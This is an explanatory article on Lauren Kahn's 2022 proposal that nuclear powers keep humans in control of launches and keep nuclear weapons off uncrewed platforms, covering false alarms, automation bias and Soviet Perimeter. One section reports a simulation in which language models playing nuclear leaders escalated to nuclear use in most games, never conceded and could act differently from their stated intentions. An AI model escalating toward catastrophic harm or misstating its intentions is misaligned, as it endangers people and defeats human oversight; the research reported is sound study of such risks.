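# Lauren Kahn's "Mending the 'Broken Arrow'": confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command

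## The essay, its author and the terms it uses

*Mending the “Broken Arrow”* is an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons by Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. She published it on 4 November 2022 in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence and foreign policy. She asked the five major nuclear powers to declare jointly that people will keep control over any use of nuclear weapons. She also asked them to keep those weapons off uncrewed platforms, which are vehicles with nobody aboard, such as aerial and underwater drones.

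Kahn writes that armed forces want AI because it processes data faster than people can and spares them repetitive work. She therefore expects militaries to extend its use from conventional warfare to nuclear command, missile warning and delivery vehicles, where it might reduce human error. But the software may have learned from inadequate or biased data, it may worsen its users' biases, and in a complicated system a minor fault can grow into a major one while the operators lose control. In past failures a person was on hand to stop the errors from compounding, and Kahn wants the nuclear powers to promise that one always will be. By her account, the promise would not require them to give anything up, because every nuclear-armed state already relied on people to launch and none had yet put machine learning (software that derives its own rules from data) into its nuclear forces. She would have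 preferred a treaty, but she thought one unlikely while the nuclear powers were at odds and feared that rigid rules might suit the technology badly later on. She instead proposed a non-binding declaration that the signatories could revise.

Kahn proposes a declaration of restraint. It includes no data exchanges, inspections or hotline, and she does not discuss how one signatory would find out that another had violated it. She also does not name the five powers. The phrase fits China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which count as nuclear-armed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had tested a device before 1967. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside that group. Elsewhere in the essay, Kahn refers to "all nuclear-armed states", which would include them.

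Kahn was writing in the ninth month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if outside powers intervened directly. In her view, the war made a treaty less likely but the common interest in avoiding an accident more obvious. Military AI was still new, and her examples of its use in Ukraine are identifying the dead, analysing radio transmissions and satellite images, making deepfakes and aiming artillery. By 2026 the Pentagon was making deals with AI companies to use their services in classified settings, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, so her essay describes an earlier stage of the technology.

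### Weapon accidents and false warnings

"Broken arrow" is the US military's term for an accident involving a nuclear weapon, such as the crash of a bomber with a bomb on board. Kahn opens with these accidents. She writes that the Pentagon released a supposedly "comprehensive" list of 32 in 1981, and that details of hundreds more came out after the Cold War.

Kahn's main historical case involved false information rather than a weapon that fell, burned or went missing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false alert of an American missile attack and reported it to his superiors as an error.

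This affects what we can conclude from the 32 accidents. When a bomber crashes, the danger comes from the weapon itself, and engineers can reduce it with locks, less sensitive explosives and stricter handling. After a false warning, every weapon may be working properly, and the danger is that a leader fires them on purpose because a report was wrong. Most of Kahn's argument concerns decisions like this. The tally of broken arrows is good evidence that nuclear organisations have accidents, but it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur or how many more AI would cause. Kahn allows that AI could, in theory, make broken arrows "much less likely". The title better fits her request about uncrewed platforms, since a drone carrying a nuclear weapon can crash like any other aircraft.

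### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and transmit or block an order to use nuclear weapons. The United States publishes a good deal about its own NC3. The inventory in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* ranges from satellites and radars to fixed and mobile command posts and the receiving terminals aboard the vehicles that would deliver the weapons. Some estimates put the US total at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

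Early warning, the first stage after a hostile missile launch, consists of the satellites, radars and analysts that detect and assess a possible attack. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a set of satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, that detects and tracks launches, and several families of large ground radars that look for incoming missiles. Staff at warning centres interpret the data. The official standard is warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Petrov's equipment was not accurate, so he had to rely on his own judgement.

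If the system detects an attack or an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who describe what is happening and may offer advice. The president alone decides, and advisers who disagree with the order must still pass it on. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in September 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. He said he would take part in a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president understood its implications.

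It then travels through US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, to bombers, submarines and missile crews across the country. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer traces this route. Machines already do some of this work. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and Kahn's frequent co-author, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a person had to activate the American launch message, the Emergency Action Message, but the system then delivered it automatically to commanders in the field. Launch officers then act on the message.

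People are therefore involved at several points on this path, which makes "human in the loop" ambiguous. The phrase means that a system cannot complete a specified action until a person approves it, and its implications depend heavily on which action is specified. A state could require a person to approve a launch but let software alone decide what counted as an attack. The president would then be approving a response to an assessment that no analyst had checked. Kahn asks for "final human confirmation" of a launch and, more loosely, for "human engagement" in early warning.

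Her other key phrase, "positive human control", means that people decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In American doctrine, the similar term "positive control" concerns whether forces carry out an authorised order. The US Department of Defense lists carrying out such orders among the purposes of its nuclear command system, along with preventing accidental or unauthorised use. A machine that transmitted every valid order would serve positive control in the doctrinal sense, but it would not help keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, as Kahn's phrase requires.

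Kahn wants to protect strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces in haste. In Horowitz's account, which emphasizes intention, stable rivals can still go to war, but only if one of them deliberately chooses to. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government that is sure it could retaliate can wait out an ambiguous alarm, but one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has reason to act on the alarm, true or false, and to want faster machines.

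### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary, usually non-binding step that rivals take to reduce uncertainty about each other and the risk of a conflict neither intends. Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount the history of CBMs in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Scharre specializes in autonomous weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow both accepted that they might go to war, but they shared an interest in preventing a war that began by accident or misunderstanding. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum creating a hotline so that their leaders could reach each other directly in a crisis.

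The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, after negotiations that began in 1967. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by the two navies, gave them a way to tell each other about ship and submarine movements, and set up regular consultations. European and North American governments formalised the idea of the CBM at their Helsinki conference in 1975.

Neither measure required anyone to give up a weapon. Arms control, as Horowitz and Scharre define it, covers agreements to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them. Kahn's proposal has elements of both arms control and confidence-building. A promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms is a promise not to field something, so it is arms control in substance under that definition. It passes for a confidence-building measure because it would not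 be legally binding and, by her account, nobody would need to dismantle anything.

Kahn's declaration is also an unusual CBM. Horowitz and Scharre borrow a four-part list from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations. The declaration is closest to the later items and includes no information sharing or inspections. The hotline gave Soviet and American leaders a working channel, and the 1972 agreement gave their navies a regular occasion to raise complaints with each other, while a declaration gives its signatories only a text. That may be worth having, and the CNAS report counts statements of principle among the possible measures, but the success of the Cold War examples is weaker evidence for Kahn's version than the shared name suggests.

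Later experience is mixed even for more elaborate measures. China and India had a series of CBMs for their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down, since both sides generally kept their commitment not to use firearms.

### Kahn's earlier work and the origin of the proposal

Kahn had been writing about CBMs for two years when the essay appeared. Her first research post was at Perry World House, a global policy think tank at the University of Pennsylvania, where she helped to launch the project on emerging technologies. She moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, and then to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which lent her to the Pentagon's policy office. In government she worked on national and international policies and norms for military AI. The essay predates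 that job, so it was a researcher's proposal, not a statement of American policy. CSET's profile page, *Lauren Kahn*, still lists the Pentagon assignment as current, but this appears to be out of date. A later biography at LLRX, a web journal on law and technology, puts the assignment in the past and gives her post as senior research analyst at CSET, and the Washington Examiner calls her a former Pentagon official.

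The line of thought starts with *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) in the journal Orbis. They argued that states that have never fought with a new technology cannot be certain how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and that talking to one another in ways borrowed from the Cold War could help them learn faster. After examining the conditions that produced the early confidence-building measures (CBMs), they concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless governments adapted them. They also described CBMs as "information-sharing and transparency-enhancing arrangements". Kahn's later declaration only just fits that description, because it has no provision for sharing anything.

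Two publications followed on 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office. One was Horowitz and Kahn's (2021) article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. Its references include the text of the Incidents at Sea Agreement and a news report on Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who had rejected AI for nuclear command and control. Kahn cited Shanahan's position again in 2022.

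The other was the CNAS report, which already contains both halves of her proposal. Horowitz and Scharre discuss thirteen possible measures, including exchanges between academics, common standards for testing military AI, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, and a version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for drones. The last two of the thirteen are strict human control over nuclear launch decisions and a ban on uninhabited nuclear launch platforms. They mention that these could take the form of non-binding statements or codes of conduct among nuclear states. Kahn appears in the acknowledgements for help with production and design.

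So the two commitments and the instrument all predated November 2022. Horowitz and Scharre offered their list as "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, expressly without advocating any item on it, and set out the benefits and drawbacks of each. Kahn, by contrast, picked the two nuclear measures, combined them in a single declaration addressed to five governments, and told those governments to agree on it now, before any of them had built the systems it would rule out.

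## How AI could lead to nuclear accidents or miscalculation

Kahn covers the technical risks, from poor training data to cascading faults, in a few sentences and mostly leaves out how each fault would reach the person who has to decide. Horowitz explains several of the missing steps in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

### Bad data and trusting operators

A machine-learning system for early warning needs examples of nuclear attacks to train on, and nobody has a stock of recorded ones. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, as Horowitz points out, so the system would learn its designers' idea of an attack. If a harmless event resembles the simulation, or an adversary feeds the sensors a false signal, the system reports an attack. The leader sees a warning, perhaps with a confidence figure, but that figure is based on the same simulated data.

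The shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that states have recorded many real missile launches and that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those records. It is harder to judge whether a launch is part of an attack, or whether unusual troop movements mean that one is coming, because that takes political and military context. Kahn expects an algorithm to misread what people are doing when it makes these judgments.

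The software's assessment then goes to a watch officer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An officer who already fears an attack, or who has never seen the system fail, may pass the alarm on without much checking. The leader then hears that the software has detected an attack and that the officer believes it is real, but the officer's agreement adds no independent evidence if he or she only went along with the software.

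People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Kahn's 2022 essay includes only cases in which the person catches the machine's error, so her later work is more balanced.

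### Old systems, short deadlines and cascades

Kahn also warns that adding complex new functions to old command systems could cause problems. She gives no example, but suppose new software sends the message "possible launch, 60% confidence" to an old display that can show only "launch" or "no launch". The commander would see "launch" even though neither component had malfunctioned. The American nuclear command system (NC3) has many separate parts, so such mismatches could occur in many places.

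Speed is a different problem because it can do harm even when every component works. Kahn argues that fast software gives militaries a reason to take people out of the process. Horowitz describes how AI could raise the risk even if nuclear forces don't use it. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time to think. It may then prepare to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, or give commanders launch authority in advance. Its leader would face pressure to decide immediately, and people under that pressure tend to rely on snap judgement.

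But faster software could also give a leader more time. Detecting a launch a minute earlier allows an extra minute to think, provided no later step in the process uses it up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which one panellist said that responding slowly can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time. A state could combine fast detection with slow response, but it would have to design its procedures that way.

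Kahn's last mechanism is the cascade, in which one small fault sets off others. In a conventional example from 2003, American Patriot air-defence units fired on friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents to an error in an automated aid, followed by human mistakes, in an organisation that used the automatic settings by default. In a nuclear crisis, the rival's leader would see only the result, such as a launch or a change of alert, and could not tell whether anyone had intended it. Kahn adds that the side whose system had failed might not understand it well enough to explain what had happened.

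### The 1983 false alarm

Kahn cites Stanislav Petrov as a person who stopped such a chain. He was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet system of early-warning satellites, not a radar operator as she writes. On the night of 26 September 1983, Oko reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and the usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflected off clouds.

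Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide how to respond. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, but that depends on how his superiors would have responded. Oko also did not use machine learning, so the incident is evidence about computerised warning in general. The danger with AI is that a government might trust it enough to cut the number of watch officers, or that an officer in Petrov's position might trust it too much to call its alarm an error.

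### What AI could improve

Kahn sees benefits as well as dangers in AI. She expects it could reduce human error and greatly improve early warning by sorting through more intelligence than analysts can. She also thinks uncrewed weapons could make nuclear forces harder to destroy, since vehicles without crews can travel farther and stay out longer.

Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Similar methods could detect a failing sensor before anyone acts on its readings, which matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

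Horowitz also thinks many gloomier accounts assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them hard, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He sees a danger in too little trust as well, since a force that ignores good software may fail to spot a false warning in time. He concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

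### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the person who checks the alarm. Suppose a warning system screens 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and sensor glitches, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or one a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000, and that the system would never miss one. Over 10,000 years it would give about 10,000 false alarms and one true one, so only about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be real.

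If a warning system produces one false alarm a year and the person checking them wrongly accepts 1%, she will confirm a nonexistent attack once a century on average. If she defers to the machine half the time, she will confirm one every two years.

Better software helps only if human checking doesn't get much worse. Suppose an upgrade cuts false alarms from one a year to one a decade, but the checker comes to trust the software so much that she accepts half of them instead of 1%. She now confirms a false attack every 20 years on average, five times as often as before. Such a decline in checking is plausible because a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

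The example stops at the checker. A confirmed alarm is not a launch, and other officials and other sensors could still expose the mistake.

### How readily people defer

In a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Among those who got AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted every switch,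 including corrections of mistakes, so the results don't show how often the advice misled people.

The newer study addresses that problem. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

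Those percentages make both groups look more careful than they were, because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. In the invented example above, a checker with the cadets' rate would confirm a false attack about once every 12 years, and one with the civilians' rate would do so every five or six years.

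Those figures can't reliably predict how a missile-warning crew would behave. The cadets were volunteers identifying aircraft in an online survey, while a crew has training for its particular task, colleagues and more than one sensor. The result suggests that training might reduce automation bias, but the study can't establish that training caused the difference. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good. A nuclear warning system would surely come with the same assurance, but its operators would have few real attacks to check it against.

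Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure probably includes many cases where participants already had the right answer and kept it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about over-trust than about under-trust.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which large language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne, of King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

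At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of the games with one, largely by escalating late.

In the simulation, a nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 past the level it chose. This resembles Kahn's worry about unintended actions that a rival cannot interpret, although Payne wrote these accidents into the simulation's rules.

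These results don't show how real NC3 systems would behave. The models weren't reading sensors or checking alarms, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The rules also favoured aggression, since the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. This may partly explain why the models did not concede. Payne did not run human players through the same games, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The study is more relevant to systems that advise commanders in a crisis, because it shows that a model can seem restrained in one setting and escalate sharply in another.

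### How much AI is in nuclear systems now

Kahn wrote in 2022 that no country yet used machine learning in its early warning, its command and control or its nuclear-armed platforms. Secrecy meant that outsiders could not fully check this claim. But in March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was "already integrated into components of NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). That September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as starting to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Neither organisation named a specific nuclear system that uses AI.

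Other accounts of AI in nuclear command are more specific and more modest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks asked them to revisit the subject, they wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear use they mentioned was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Agahi describes American early warning as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the data, and writes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

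Kahn's statement therefore no longer holds for the United States if command and control includes the software that protects it. None of these accounts describes machine learning being used to judge whether an attack is under way, the narrower point that matters most for her argument. They contain even less information about Russia or China. But AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system, through the intelligence reports a leader reads beforehand, and a count of AI components inside NC3 would not capture that influence.

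### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to risk using AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A government that doubts it could retaliate may accept the extra risk of error to be sure of responding at all, while a more confident government has little to gain from doing so.

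This would help explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system, while Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz presents this as a prediction that has yet to be tested. His argument depends on how secure states feel, and AI may change that too. If drones and sensors made mobile missiles and submarines easier to track, a state that feels secure today could become nervous. He doubts this will happen soon, because an attacker would have to find many moving targets at once and hit them before they moved again.

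If he is right, the temptation is strongest in states with small or vulnerable arsenals. He names North Korea and, more tentatively, Pakistan, and neither is among the five powers Kahn asked to sign.

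## The two commitments: human confirmation of launch and no nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms

Under Kahn's first commitment, the nuclear powers would "always keep a human in the loop for nuclear command and control", and a person would give final confirmation before any launch. Near the end of the essay, Kahn describes the measure more broadly, as "human engagement in early warning, command and control" and on platforms that carry nuclear weapons. She doesn't remark on the change, but governments drafting the declaration would have to choose one wording. In the table, "final human confirmation" is the narrow reading and "human engagement" is the broad one.

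| Stage | Narrow reading: must a person take part? | Wide reading: must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: sensors register a possible attack | No | Yes, in some role |
| Assessment: analysts or software judge whether the attack is real | No | Yes |
| Options: the leader receives a list of possible responses | No | Yes |
| Decision: the leader orders nuclear use or declines to | Yes, if the leader's order is the final confirmation | Yes |
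| Transmission: the order travels to the forces | No | Yes, in some role |
| Launch: the forces fire | Yes, if the launch crew's action is the final confirmation | Yes |

Kahn doesn't specify whose confirmation is final. She describes a chain of people from the national leader to the launch officers, so she probably wants both to confirm. But a state could satisfy the narrow wording with only one of them. A president's order could launch missiles automatically, without launch officers, or a junior officer could launch without hearing from the president.

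"Command and control" is just as open to interpretation. Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that American doctrine gives it five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Keeping a person in the loop for all five would mean overseeing even the software that helped to write a war plan years before a crisis. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the corresponding term in China refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems. The two countries could therefore agree to the same wording but commit to different things.

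### Whether the promise costs anything

Kahn is right that the first commitment, human confirmation of launch, matches current practice. But a state that signs gives up the option of launching without that confirmation, which some governments may value.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain why in *Out of the Loop*. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A machine takes no account of retaliation unless somebody programs it to, so a leader who hands it the launch decision makes the threat more credible. They tested this idea by surveying British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. All three surveys gave some evidence that an automated nuclear threat was more credible or more effective than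 an explicit threat under human control, though the results were not consistent. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they expect some states to be tempted and note that a few scholars have already urged the United States to build one.

The advantage may be smaller outside a survey. Respondents only had to read about the automated system, whereas a real adversary would want proof that it existed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation is hard to demonstrate because it resides in software. They compare the problem to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first has lost control of the car.

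So the United States would probably give up very little by making the narrow promise, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would give up more. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", in SIPRI's translation, which leaves open what Russia might want later.

The wide reading could require changes to existing equipment. A Russian missile fired with no flight plan loaded reportedly heads by default for its wartime target in the United States, and Russia and the United States could both reportedly retarget their missiles within ten seconds. If "human engagement" meant involving a person at every such step, both countries would have to slow down systems they designed for speed.

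### The Soviet Perimeter system

Kahn's test case for the first commitment is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike had killed the leadership. She calls it the closest thing there has been to nuclear command without a human in the loop, but says it "merely delegated authority" to junior officers, who still had to decide whether to launch.

Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct the system from interviews with former Soviet officers. Commanders would have switched it on in a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.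 Those officers would have fired communication rockets to fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Some former officials said in interviews that the Soviet Union had studied the system and perhaps developed it but never put it into service, although they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that it was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "semiautonomous", which fits most of the evidence.

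Kahn is therefore right that people kept the last decision, as far as anyone outside Russia can tell. But she conflates two checks when she writes that the system waited for "sensor inputs from Soviet leadership". The sensors monitored for explosions, while a separate test of the communications link checked on the leadership. Her word "merely" also understates what the machine did. It would have determined whether the country was under nuclear attack and whether its leaders were dead or cut off, and the officers in the bunker would probably have had little way to check either finding.

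Perimeter would nevertheless pass Kahn's narrow test, since a human confirmed the launch. It is not obvious whether it should fail a stricter one. According to the former officers, the Soviet Union kept the system secret because its purpose was to reassure its own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. The automation may therefore have given people more time to assess a warning, even though it took judgement away from them later in the process.

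### Approving a launch on bad information

A person can confirm a launch and still be wrong because a machine has distorted the facts. The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War, without modern AI and with humans making every decision. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, which tracked the balance of forces with the United States. It was meant to show Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leaders already feared, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the leaders, many of them engineers, found its numbers especially persuasive.

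Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) bases its case against commitments like Kahn's on this kind of failure. AI can report things that are not there, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and an adversary can tamper with it. The resulting errors can spread through a complex system even if a human makes the final decision. Saltini and Pan conclude that commitments to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless each state can also show that the chance of an accidental launch is below a fixed limit.

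For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as one accidental launch in 10 million years. They take this approach from the regulation of civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and engineers used event trees to estimate whether a plant met it. An event tree is a diagram that starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard, with a probability for every branch.

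For example, using invented numbers, suppose an AI warning system reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, the operators who check the source data miss it 1 time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch 1 time in 10. Together, these give one accidental launch in a million years, a rate ten times the suggested limit. If the operators come to trust the AI and miss half its errors, the rate rises to one launch in 20,000 years. A human gives the final confirmation in both cases, so both satisfy Kahn's narrow commitment.

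The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the backup system and the operators both rely on the same corrupted data, the real risk is higher. The same problem weakens Saltini and Pan's alternative, which is less convincing than their criticism of the human-in-the-loop promise. They concede that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and those are the failures at issue here. They accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, and nobody could check a figure of 1 in 10 million against experience.

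Shanahan still opposes giving algorithms control over nuclear weapons, but he now thinks the growing agreement on that point draws attention away from a harder question, which is how AI outside nuclear systems shapes what leaders believe. Suppose an image-recognition model in a conventional intelligence system mislabels some trucks as missile launchers. An analyst's AI assistant repeats the error in a summary, which reaches the president's advisers during a crisis. No nuclear system in this example has used AI, and the president may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants leaders to state publicly that humans will keep control, but he considers that promise far from sufficient.

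Writing for SIPRI, Su and colleagues find that states have not settled what they mean by "human in the loop", "human on the loop" (a person who supervises and can intervene) or "human control". The United States promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. "Informing" a decision covers much more than the final confirmation Kahn proposes, but no government has fully explained which actions are critical. Officials from some states without nuclear weapons have also said in private that they worry a promise that humans will decide may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

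Kahn's wider wording addresses part of this. If people must take part in early warning, an analyst has a chance to catch a false report before it reaches the leader, as Petrov did. But "engagement" could also mean an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button, and automation bias makes that a realistic outcome. A better text would specify what the person must be able to see. Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", which were interpretations of a flash of light measured by satellites. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have made over-trust less likely, though it would have added a step for the operator.

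A declaration could require that kind of access to the underlying data, which would help with faults inside the warning system. It would not help with Shanahan's mislabelled trucks, because Kahn does not propose human checks on intelligence that reaches a leader from outside early warning.

### What counts as an uncrewed platform

Kahn's second commitment is that nuclear states should "avoid placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous platforms". This covers drones that a pilot flies by radio from the ground, which are uncrewed but not autonomous, as well as drones that act autonomously, for example by continuing a mission when the radio link fails.

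Ballistic missiles are the obvious difficulty for a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, since they carry most American and Russian warheads and never have a crew. Kahn exempts them because a chain of people has to launch them. Horowitz and colleagues make the exception more neatly by distinguishing launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes, which carry the warhead to its target and do not return. A ban on uncrewed platforms would then not cover missiles.

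The declaration may also not cover Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone that Kahn names as a worrying example. Poseidon is in effect a giant torpedo. A submarine's crew launches it on a one-way trip, so Russia could call it a delivery vehicle and sign. But the Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that it can also wait at a fixed spot in the ocean and start when it receives a signal, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (凤凰网, 2026). A Poseidon in that role would be a nuclear weapon on patrol with nobody aboard, which is what Kahn wants to prevent. To include it, the declaration would have to cover any vehicle that can wait with a warhead after leaving its crew, whether or not it returns.

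### Poseidon and the B-21 in late 2026

Kahn wrote in 2022 that Poseidon might not yet be in service, and four years later Russia is still testing it. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine of a class meant to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). It can reportedly carry six Poseidons, each with a range of 10,000 kilometres. According to 凤凰网, the navy may receive the submarine within a year or two, and Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

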